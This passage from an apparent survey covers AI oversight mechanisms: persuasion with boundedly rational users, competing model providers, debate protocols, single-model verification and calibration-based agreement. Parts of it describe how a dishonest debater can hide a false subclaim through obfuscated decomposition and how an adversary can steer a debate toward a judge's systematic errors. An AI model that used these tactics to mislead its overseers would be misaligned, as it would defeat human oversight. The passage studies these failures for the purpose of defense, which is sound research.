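The proof of the second result uses robustification. Mixing enough honest recommendations into any scheme to which the receiver responds with small errors makes those same responses exactly optimal. The modified scheme cannot beat the classic optimum, and the original scheme is close to the modified one, so the original can beat that optimum by at most a small amount.

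For drug approval, the bound is 3γ. With γ = 1/9, it allows the company to lose or gain up to 1/3, while the company actually loses 0.07 with the 40 percent trial and gains 0.08 with the lenient regulator. The bound loosens quickly in larger problems. With 100 equally likely states and Δ = 0.1, it becomes 1,000γ, which is informative only when γ is less than 0.001. Someone who asks a chatbot an open-ended question faces many more than 100 possible states.

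The later paper *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) relaxes the condition on actions to require only that no action be weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the other actions is at least as good in every state. Its bounds still grow without limit as the probability of the rarest state approaches zero.

It matters whether errors are small every time or only on average. A regulator whose average loss is at most 0.01 can still make a few large mistakes. The company can secure approval for 66 percent of drugs if each of her decisions is within 0.01 of the best, but for at most 51 percent if only her average loss is within 0.01. In the second case, the company's best trial passes about 38 percent of the bad drugs, and in the worst case she rejects 12 percent of the drugs that pass. In general, an average error of γ can reduce the sender's payoff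 by an amount proportional to √γ, which is much larger than γ when errors are small.

All these bounds concern the sender's payoff. The receiver has only a modest guarantee, which follows from the definition. Information cannot hurt a perfect decision maker who understands it, so a receiver who stays within γ of the best response to every message does at most γ worse than she could with her prior alone. The lenient regulator could be right 67 percent of the time using only her prior, and her γ is 11 percentage points, so she is guaranteed to be right at least 56 percent of the time. She is right 58 percent of the time. A perfectly aligned tester would have made her right every time, but the argument does not guarantee her more than the 56 percent minimum.

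The floor also assumes that she knows the design of the trial well enough to judge what a pass is worth. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) applies robustification when the sender has only an estimate of the receiver's prior, and obtains a scheme that is approximately optimal for the actual prior, but the receiver still has to know the scheme. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) makes this criticism of robust schemes in general, and studies a receiver who estimates the sender's scheme from experience. A chatbot user, who knows a model only from its past answers, is closer to this kind of receiver.

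Allowing for the receiver's errors also makes the sender's problem harder. If the receiver is perfectly rational, the sender never needs more messages than there are actions, because it can recommend an action. Yang and Zhang show that this many messages may not be enough when the receiver only approximately best responds and the sender wants to maximize its worst-case payoff. In their example, recommending actions guarantees at most half the payoff of a scheme with more messages, although the example needs an error allowance as large as the whole range of utilities. They prove that n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ messages are always enough for n actions, which is 32 messages for 4 actions and more than 10 million for 20.

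Their algorithms find the best scheme efficiently when there are few actions or few states. No efficient algorithm solves the general problem exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, but a somewhat slower method gets as close to the optimum as desired. Modeling users more realistically therefore makes the provider's problem harder, so it is less plausible that providers play optimally.

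### Small mistakes when providers compete

With several providers, arbitrarily small mistakes can do lasting damage. In the earlier example of a doctor and two drug makers, each maker's utility equals the doctor's, plus 0.5 whenever she prescribes its drug. Suppose she sees two kinds of patient and can tell them apart. For 40 percent of patients, one drug is clearly better (0.5 against 0.2), but only the models have the information to tell which. For the other 60 percent, the drugs are nearly equivalent (0.5 against 0.499), and she can tell which is better without the models. In both groups, each drug is better half of the time. Market alignment still holds exactly.

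If neither model reveals anything, the doctor splits both groups evenly between the drugs. She gets 0.44 and each maker gets 0.69. If maker B's model then starts naming the better drug, a perfect doctor gets 0.50 and maker B gets 0.75. Maker B gains by being honest, so silence is not an equilibrium.

Now the doctor has one small weakness: when maker B's own model keeps recommending drug A, she comes to think well of drug A and prescribes it to all the nearly equivalent patients. She loses at most 0.001 per patient by doing this, but maker B loses 30 percent of all patients. Its payoff drops to 0.60, so maker B is better off staying silent. If she reacts in the same way to any informative model, even the most self-serving rule would give maker B no more than 0.64. The same is true for maker A, so silence becomes an equilibrium.

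The doctor loses 0.06, sixty times what she could lose from her largest mistake alone. The loss stays near 0.06 even if the nearly equivalent drugs differ by only a millionth, which makes her mistakes much smaller. She makes no mistakes in the equilibrium itself, but the providers stay silent because of how she would react if one of them spoke.

The error breaks the step in Theorem 1 that requires the outcome after a switch to be the same no matter who switched. Quantal response avoids this problem because a user who estimates two drugs at 0.5 and 0.499 chooses them almost equally often, whichever model informed her. The quantal theorem therefore holds even if she makes frequent mistakes, as long as they depend only on her estimates and not on whose model produced them. This condition needs to be tested empirically, and brand loyalty is a reason to doubt that people meet it.

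### Mistakes of unknown size or known direction

A provider may not know how rational its users are. Feng and colleagues study this problem for a quantal receiver with two actions. They prove that when the sender knows the receiver's λ and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, as with the drug company, a less rational receiver gets more information. For a regulator with λ = 20, the company's best trial passes about 37 percent of the bad drugs and wins approval for 55 percent of all drugs. She is right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a perfectly rational regulator, because the company has to give her more information to persuade her.

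Noise helps her only up to a point. At λ = 1 the trial is even more informative, but she uses it so poorly that she is right only about 65 percent of the time.

If the company doesn't know λ, it can use a trial designed for a perfectly rational regulator. Feng and colleagues show that the company always gets at least half of what it would get if it knew λ, provided the trial groups the favorable states into one message and reveals each remaining unfavorable state separately. Trials that also group the unfavorable states together work equally well with a perfectly rational regulator, but can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor with an imperfect one.

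Feng and colleagues prove, however, that when a sender's payoff also depends on the state, no single scheme secures any fixed fraction of the optimum across all levels of rationality, even with only two states. The doctor's drug makers are such senders, since each cares about the patient as well as its own sales. If there are two states and λ is known to within some factor, a guarantee is possible again, but it weakens in proportion to that factor. These results, too, measure what the sender loses by not knowing how rational its audience is.

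Other mistakes have a known direction. Chen and Lin's framework includes, as a special case, small errors in how the receiver updates her beliefs, of the kind studied in de Clippel and Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022). A sender who knows the distortion can plan for it, and in the drug trial the receiver may end up better or worse off.

Suppose first that the regulator is conservative and moves only 80 percent of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. To bring her belief to 1/2, the company must raise the correct posterior to about 0.54, so it can pass only 42 percent of the bad drugs. She is then right 72 percent of the time, which is more often than if she updated fully.

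Suppose instead that she weighs the trial result correctly but neglects the base rate, reasoning as if half of drugs were good when only a third are. After a pass, she believes the drug is good with probability 1/(1 + x), where x is the share of bad drugs that pass. This is never below 1/2, so she approves any drug that passes, and the company can pass them all. She is then right one third of the time, like the regulator who believes whatever she reads. If she gives the base rate half its proper weight (by taking the square root of the prior odds), the company passes 71 percent of the bad drugs and she is right 53 percent of the time.

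Chen and Lin's theorem does not cover the regulator who ignores the base rate completely. Her belief after a pass is 1/2 when it should be 1/3, and approving lowers her expected utility by 1/3. At γ = 1/3, the bound of 3γ equals 1, which is the company's entire range of payoffs.

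## Asking the user only for simple judgments

A protocol designer can give the user a task so simple that she rarely gets it wrong, instead of asking how much error the protocol can tolerate. Economists have designed auctions and voting rules this way for decades. More recently, computer scientists have tried to do the same for people who supervise AI models more capable than themselves.

### Rules that make the right choice easy

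A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If she bids $120, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. If she bids $80, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. So she should bid $100, and she can work this out without a prior or a prediction of anyone's strategy.

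Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, ask what a designer can achieve without knowing what the participants believe about one another. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, a rule works under all possible beliefs exactly when honesty is an *ex post equilibrium*. Each participant then does best by reporting honestly whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest too. If each person's information matters only to herself, as with the painting, honesty is also a dominant strategy.

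When the value of something to one participant depends on what another knows, honest reporting may be the best choice only if the others are honest too. Suppose two companies have each surveyed an oil field, and the field is worth to each company its own survey figure plus half of the other's. The company with the higher report wins and pays one and a half times the loser's report. A company with a figure of 10, facing an honest rival with 6, gets a field worth 13 for a price of 9. But if the rival's true figure is 0 and it reports 9, the honest company pays 13.5 for a field worth 10. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Bergemann and Morris now lead one of the funded projects, which applies mechanism and information design to aligning and controlling AI.

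People often miss dominant strategies, even in the painting auction. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why with a stricter definition. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible outcome from the point where the two diverge is at least as good as the other's best. Bidding $100 in a sealed auction fails this test because its worst outcome is losing and gaining nothing, while the best outcome of bidding $120 is winning the painting for almost nothing. To see that $100 is right, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

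In an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, staying in up to $100 is obviously dominant for a bidder who values the item at $100. If the price is $70, quitting gives her nothing, and she can't do worse than that by staying in until $100. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if someone unable to reason case by case can recognize it as dominant. In his laboratory experiments, people found the dominant strategy substantially more often when it was obviously dominant.

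*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) allows up to k participants to be faulty, meaning that they may behave in any way, and nobody knows who they are. Everyone else must have a strategy that is best no matter who the faulty participants are or what they do. Suppose seven engineers all know whether a bridge is safe, and a majority vote decides whether to open it. If at most two are faulty, the honest engineers always have enough votes to win, and none of them can gain by lying. Eliaz shows that a wide class of decision rules can tolerate k faulty participants out of n if k is less than n/2 − 1.

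*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) adapts dominance to players with limited computing power. An action is *feasibly dominant* if the player knows of no situation in which another action would have served her better. In a large auction of broadcasting licenses, finding the best allocation can take too long, so the auctioneer uses a shortcut. A bidder might then gain by misstating her values in a way that steers the shortcut to a better allocation. Nisan and Ronen let her submit any such trick along with her honest bid. The auctioneer runs the shortcut with and without the trick and keeps the better allocation, so she knows of no lie that would benefit her.

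None of this carries over directly to advice. A bidder knows what the painting is worth to her, but a regulator who reads "pass" has no dominant strategy, because the right response depends on how the company designed the trial. To keep the user's task simple, the protocol has to establish how far she can rely on a message before she acts on it. It can test the model in advance or have another model look for mistakes in its answers.

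### Choosing a model by its track record

Collina and colleagues analyze a game in which the user tries every model and then consults only the best one. The providers commit to their conversation rules as before. The user learns how much expected utility each model would give her on its own and picks the one that gives the most, with ties going to the model listed first. Providers whose models she rejects still care about what she does.

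**Theorem 6.** If market alignment holds with error ε, the user's expected utility in every Nash equilibrium of this game is at least U* − 2ε, where U* is the aligned benchmark.

The bound is the same as in Theorem 1, but the theorem no longer needs to assume that the outcome is the same whichever provider switches to the most helpful rule, C*, because the new game guarantees it. Suppose the user gets less than U* − 2ε in some equilibrium. If any one provider switched to C*, its model would beat all the others, so she would choose it. She hears only from the model she chooses, so the outcome would not depend on which provider had switched. Since no provider gains by switching, the same weighted sum as before shows that she gets at least U* − 2ε, a contradiction. The proof uses market alignment only for outcomes that occur in equilibrium or under C*, so the weighted average may be far from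 her utility for other outcomes.

In the example with the doctor and two drug makers, suppose the doctor prescribes whatever her chosen model recommends. Each maker wants its model to recommend its own drug for every patient. If both models do this, her payoff is 0.35 with either one, so she chooses the first on the list, maker A's, and maker B also gets 0.35. But maker B can have its model recommend drug A for one in ten of the patients who need it. The doctor's payoff from that model is then 0.365, so she switches to it, which raises maker B's payoff to 0.84. Maker A can win her back by making its model slightly more honest than maker B's. This competition stops only when both models always recommend the better drug.

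As Collina and colleagues state it, the theorem keeps all five idealizations, but the proof needs much less. Suppose she has fixed habits, such as asking one question and following the recommendation, and let U* be the most that any model could achieve for a person with those habits. Every step of the proof still holds, provided that she picks the model that really serves her best and that her habits don't depend on whose model it is. (The doctor whose opinion of drug A rose when maker B's model recommended it would break this second condition.)

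The user therefore doesn't need optimal questions, correct posteriors or optimal actions, but the benchmark may be lower. For the doctor who follows recommendations, it is still 0.5, the most she could get. The user also doesn't need to know the prior if she can try the models on cases like the ones she will face later. None of this relaxes the assumption that the providers are in equilibrium, and they must also leave their models unchanged after the trial.

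A real trial gives her only an average over a limited number of tasks. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading this can be. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average over n independent tasks differs from the true value by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). For all k models to be within t with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2t²)

With 5 models, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,060 tasks per model. Doubling the number of models raises it only to about 1,200, but measuring to within t = 0.01 takes about 26,500. A doctor who consulted a model for 20 patients a day would need 53 working days to test one model and more than a year to test five. An outside evaluator could do the testing once for many users who had the same aims and habits. These are worst-case numbers, and fewer tasks are enough when the models' results vary little.

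The proof survives errors in selection. If every measured average is within t of the truth, the model she picks is within 2t of the best one. A model that switches to C* is certain to win if it is better than all its rivals by more than 2t, and this must be so if her equilibrium utility is more than 4t below U*. The original argument then applies. Allowing also for the probability δ that some measurement is further off, she gets at least

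U* − max(2ε, 4t) − δ

With t and δ both at 0.05, the possible loss is 0.25 even if market alignment is perfect. Cutting it to 0.10 by reducing t alone takes about 17,000 tasks per model, but the loss shrinks steadily as the measurements improve. By contrast, when the doctor consulted both models at once, a tiny bias in her choices caused a loss sixty times the largest loss a single mistake could cause.

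Averages also hide rare disasters. A model that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,060 tasks without such a failure.

### Debate before a limited judge

The user can build a track record only for tasks whose results she can score. She may be unable to tell whether a long contract is sound or a research project is free of errors, even after seeing it. For such tasks, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI models to argue against each other before a human judge. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Collina and colleagues point out that these debaters are trained only to win, whereas the providers in their own setting want to influence what the user does.

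In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, without comparing every destination. She needs no prior over destinations and no model of how the debaters choose their words. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

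"AI safety via debate" proves a theorem about an idealized judge, a computer program that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that stays practical as questions get longer). Alone, the program can answer questions in the class P. If it checks answers proposed by one model, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If it judges a debate between two models that both play optimally, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

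For example, suppose two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers are below 2¹⁰⁰. One debater states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Her only other work is some addition. The honest debater, however, must know the exact number of primes in every range that comes up, and no known method can count them in a reasonable time. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs.

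The judge can also skip most of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of it she has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. If the computation consists of s elementary logic operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, enough to locate the disputed operation and check it. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. The paper also proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters again have unlimited computing power.

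*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. It considers tasks that a person could check by reading a complete written argument, however long, and judging each step. In the debate, one side writes out the argument, the other points to a mistake, and the human judges only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If the full check takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work (on the order of T log T), even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol also involves questioning separate copies of each model that cannot communicate, which makes it hard to keep a lie consistent.

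The theorem requires the debaters to predict human judgments very accurately, since they must fill in every step that no human looks at. It also treats the human's answer as correct by definition. When people disagree, a second version of the protocol treats the proportion who say "yes" as the truth. For instance, if a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, one model might exclude a study because it predicts that three quarters of human raters would find it flawed. If the other model objects, the protocol polls raters and checks whether the proportion is close to three quarters.

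This version needs on the order of K² judgments, where K measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in people's opinions. That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it is very large. With K = 1, the published protocol draws roughly 20 million judgments to settle a dispute, because it has to estimate a proportion closely enough to detect an error of 1/600. (The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.) The honest side is then guaranteed only a 60 percent chance of winning, so the debate has to be repeated to get a reliable verdict.

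### Arguments whose flaws neither side can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, which a debate can avoid by splitting a claim into parts and examining only one. But Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can split a claim so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these statements must be false, but finding it requires factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The honest debater can only guess. If the argument has d levels with q parts each, the chance of guessing correctly at every level is 1 in qᵈ.

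Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the honest side express uncertainty instead. (A revision of July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem, and the account here follows it.) The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely each combination of true and false is.
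3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and they repeat step 2 for that subclaim.
4. At the bottom level, a human judges one small claim.

In each round, the prover earns points if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with those from the previous round and the prover predicted the direction of the error. The last round compares the estimate with the human's verdict. Later rounds carry higher stakes.

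In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each statement a 90 percent chance of being true and correctly gives the claim that all ten are true a probability of zero. If the prover picks a statement and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero, and the estimator wins without knowing which statement is false.

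An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has probability e of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. Suppose a claim rests on a majority of published studies, and two thirds of all studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof whose ten steps must all be correct has ρ = 10. If every efficient way of splitting up a true claim is unstable, the prover can lose even though she is right. Instability doesn't help a dishonest prover, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

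Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, the prover answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly if, for nearly every question, she can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument. With ρ = 2 and five levels, keeping wrong answers below 5 percent requires both conditions to hold on all but at most 1 in 6,400 questions.

The human makes one judgment per debate, and training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. With ρ = 2 and five levels of five subclaims each, that is about 32 debates, compared with 3,125 for blind guessing. The theorem's bound on the estimator's work is much larger. For the same case, ignoring constant factors, it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ times the length of the question, counted in operations that may each call the prover's model. A trained estimator might need far less than this upper limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee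 it.

The equilibrium is also weaker than a dominant strategy. For every prover there is an estimator that does well against her, but it has to suit that prover and does well only on average over questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, a defender splits a claim into subclaims. A challenger then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses at once, or picks a subclaim to debate next.

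Suppose the defender says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but at most half do. The defender must then be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a challenger who randomly picks one of the papers said to support the claim has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one that doesn't. If the defender says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper could reverse the result, and the challenger objects that the argument is too sensitive.

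Three levels of 99 subclaims produce 970,299 small claims at the bottom. If the defender is lying, a challenger who samples in this way has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of reaching a false one in each debate, so 293 debates expose the liar with 99 percent probability. An honest defender who can split each claim correctly wins every time. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides on each individual question (with overwhelming probability in the challenger's case). Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

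They argue that training models toward a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice than training toward the earlier kind of equilibrium. But a theorem about winning strategies doesn't show that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the field's theory should center on learning.

### Checking a single model

Debate also requires two equally able models, one of which is honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and prove guarantees for a single untrusted model. Their main assumption is that the answer is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it changed.

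Suppose a model's verdict that a contract is sound is based on 10,000 small judgments, and changing any 2 percent of them would not change the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, more than 200 of the judgments must be wrong, and a random sample of 228 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the model could change its answers after learning which ones the human will check. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the model commit to a mathematical summary of all its answers at the start.

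The model must carry out the whole computation, including predicting every human judgment, but this takes only polynomial time. The number of judgments the human makes is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the fraction of errors the result can tolerate. Some such condition is unavoidable, because no single-model protocol of this kind works for all computations, according to a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that Chen and colleagues cite. Chen and colleagues suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

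### When the judge is wrong

In debate, the human answers easier questions, but the guarantees assume that she answers them correctly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave as an open problem what happens when she answers some of them incorrectly.

Even rare human errors can cause an honest defender to fail. In the example with 293 debates, if the human rejects a true claim 1 percent of the time, at random, an honest defender gets through all the debates only 5 percent of the time. Counting rejections instead of acting on a single one would fix this. A human who errs 1 percent of the time in both directions rejects about 1 percent of an honest defender's claims and at least 2.5 percent of a liar's, and about 2,000 debates are enough to tell these rates apart.

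But this solution works only if the errors are random, and in a debate the opponent helps choose the question. Suppose the human always misjudges the same 1 percent of the 970,299 small claims, or about 9,700 of them. A dishonest challenger needs to find only one of these and steer the debate to it. Running more debates doesn't help, and neither does polling more people if they share the misconception. The error rate that matters is the one on questions an adversary chooses, which can be far higher than the average.

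*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly accounts for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often, in each round of questioning, a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever uses the protocol has to supply these rates. In the model of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a debate always ends in disagreement, so a judge too weak to tell which side is right does little better than a coin flip. The paper proposes letting the two debaters agree where they can, which makes the outcome depend less on the judge.

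In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple classifier, which acted as the judge. The judge could hardly be misled, because the revealed pixels were always genuine. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four pixels from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

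Arguments in ordinary language make it easier for a dishonest debater to mislead the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that debate lets a weaker model give a stronger one more accurate training rewards. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. In all four, the success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

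## Replacing Bayesian updating with calibration

A protocol can simplify the judgments a user makes, but some information is available only to her. For example, a doctor notices how a patient reacts to touch and has to combine this with a model's prediction. In the standard theory, she does so by Bayes' rule, starting from a prior that she and the model share. Calibration is weaker and requires only that predictions match outcomes on average. Anyone with good records can check this, and simple algorithms can guarantee it. Theorems based on calibration don't assume exact posteriors or a shared correct prior, which are two of the five idealizations.

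### What Aumann's theorem demands

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. If their posterior probabilities for some event are *common knowledge* (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can reach this agreement by taking turns stating their current probabilities, and Aaronson later bounded the number of messages they need.

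Suppose a patient has one of six equally likely diseases, numbered 1 to 6, and a drug works only against diseases 2 and 3. A doctor's examination narrows the disease to 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. A model's data narrow it to 1–3, 4–5 or 6. The patient has disease 1, and the doctor and the model take turns giving the probability that the drug will work.

1. The doctor has narrowed the disease to 1 or 2, so she says 1/2.
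2. The model has narrowed it to 1, 2 or 3. The doctor's answer rules out 5 and 6, which the model had already excluded, so it replies 2/3.
3. The doctor still cannot tell disease 1 from disease 2, and repeats 1/2.
4. The model can now exclude disease 3. If the patient had it, the doctor would have started with 3 and 4, the reply of 2/3 would have ruled out 4, and she would have said 1. The model lowers its answer to 1/2, and they agree.

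The model could infer something from receiving the same number twice only because it had information about what every possible examination would have shown and what the doctor would have said in a case that did not occur. The model and the doctor also both needed the correct prior. This is manageable with six diseases, but nobody could write down the corresponding table for real patients.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian updating with a much weaker condition, a form of calibration, and shows that two parties who satisfy it reach agreement with the same bounds as Bayesian parties.

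### From weather forecasts to conversations

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, on 20 percent of the days for which she predicts 20 percent, and so on. If p is her prediction and y is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), then for every value v

sum of (p − y) over all days with p = v is 0

Someone with no skill at meteorology can make calibrated forecasts by predicting a 30 percent chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 30 percent of days. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration as a matter of degree that depends on how finely one sorts the cases. The constant forecast is calibrated if all days go into one group, but if every distinguishable case has its own group, only the best possible prediction is calibrated.

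*Conversation calibration* lies between these extremes. It sorts days by both the party's own prediction and the other party's previous message. Suppose the forecaster predicts a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, each time after seeing a computer model's forecast. On 50 of those days the computer's forecast was 90 percent, and it rained on 45. On the other 50 the computer's forecast was 50 percent, and it rained on 25. It rained on 70 days in total, so she is calibrated. But she is not conversation-calibrated, because she could have done better by using the computer's forecast.

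Let pₖ be the prediction in round k of a conversation, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A party is conversation-calibrated if, in each of its rounds and for every pair of values v and v′,

Σ 1[pₖ = v] × 1[pₖ₋₁ = v′] × (pₖ − y) = 0

where the sum runs over all days on which the conversation reaches round k. A Bayesian's predictions would be correct on average given the entire conversation, which is much harder to achieve. With predictions rounded to the nearest tenth, there are about 26 billion possible conversations of ten messages, but only 121 pairs of consecutive messages.

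Many people would find it difficult to state a probability for every possible outcome. In the decision version, each side names only the action it considers best. Now pₖ and y are lists with one entry per outcome, and bₖ is the best action according to pₖ. *Decision conversation calibration* requires, for every pair of actions a and a′,

Σ 1[bₖ = a] × 1[bₖ₋₁ = a′] × (pₖ − y) = 0

With three treatments, each round has nine pairs of recommendation and answer to check. For example, on the days when the model recommended surgery and the doctor answered with medication, her average prediction for each outcome has to match how often that outcome occurred. Her predictions for individual patients can be wrong as long as the errors cancel.

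### The agreement protocol

The protocol of Collina and colleagues runs over many days, with one case per day:

1. A patient arrives. The model receives its data and the doctor makes her own observations.
2. The model predicts the probability that a treatment will work.
3. The doctor answers with her own probability.
4. They continue to take turns, revising their predictions, until two consecutive ones differ by less than ε.
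5. Both learn whether the treatment worked and add the result to their records.

Any existing model can take part. Its first message each day is its ordinary prediction. For the later rounds, its designers divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow buckets and run a separate copy of a simple forecasting algorithm for each combination of round and bucket. If the doctor's answer in round 2 is 0.63, the reply comes from the copy for round 3 and the bucket containing 0.63. Once the outcome is known, the designers update only the copies used that day.

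This sorts the days by the doctor's last answer, as conversation calibration does. If every copy is calibrated on its own days, the model is conversation-calibrated no matter how the doctor behaves. For yes-or-no outcomes, one suitable algorithm guarantees that, after n days, changing its predictions by at most 2√n + 1 in total would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 days, this bound is 201, or about 0.02 per prediction. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

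The copies see only past outcomes, so after the first message the model's predictions depend on the patient only through the conversation so far, and the procedure gives the model no new way to use its own data.

### Why disagreements run out

Suppose that on 100 days the model predicts 0.5 and the doctor answers 0.7. If she is conversation-calibrated, the treatment works on 70 of those days. The squared error of a prediction p for an outcome y is (p − y)². The model's total squared error is 100 × 0.5² = 25, while hers is 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21. The improvement of 4 equals 100 × (0.7 − 0.5)². In general, when one party predicts v′ on n days and a calibrated party answers v, the total squared error falls by n(v − v′)².

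Now suppose that after K rounds the two sides still disagree on more than a fraction δ of days. In each round they differed by at least ε on at least that many days, so the average squared error over all days fell by at least ε²δ. It was at most 1 to begin with and cannot go below 0. Therefore

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ)

Agreement within 0.1 on 90 percent of days means setting ε and δ to 0.1, which gives a limit of 1,000 rounds. The same argument shows that conversation makes predictions more accurate, because each round of disagreement lowers the average error.

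This limit is higher than necessary. Once the doctor has given one calibrated answer, the average squared error is at most 1/4, so perfectly calibrated parties would finish within about 250 more rounds, which is still far more than any consultation would have.

When the two sides exchange only actions, they agree if each considers the other's recommendation to be within ε of the best. The proof tracks the user's utility instead of squared error. Suppose the doctor's predictions imply that her action is better than the model's by at least ε. Since her predictions are correct on average for that pair of recommendations, her action really is better by at least ε on average. Each round of disagreement yields a gain proportional to ε instead of ε², so the limit is about 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. This limit is not directly comparable to the earlier one, because ε is a difference in utility here and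 was a difference in probability there.

Calibration is only approximate when records are finite. The limit for exchanging numbers then doubles, provided the records are long enough. If both sides use the procedure with buckets, records on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases are long enough.

| ε | δ | Rounds, exchanging numbers | Rounds, exchanging actions | Cases needed for numbers, ignoring constants |
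|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 200 | 64 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 trillion |

A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need about 200,000 years to see a billion. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest the theorem is more useful for automated systems with large volumes of data than for one person's conversations.

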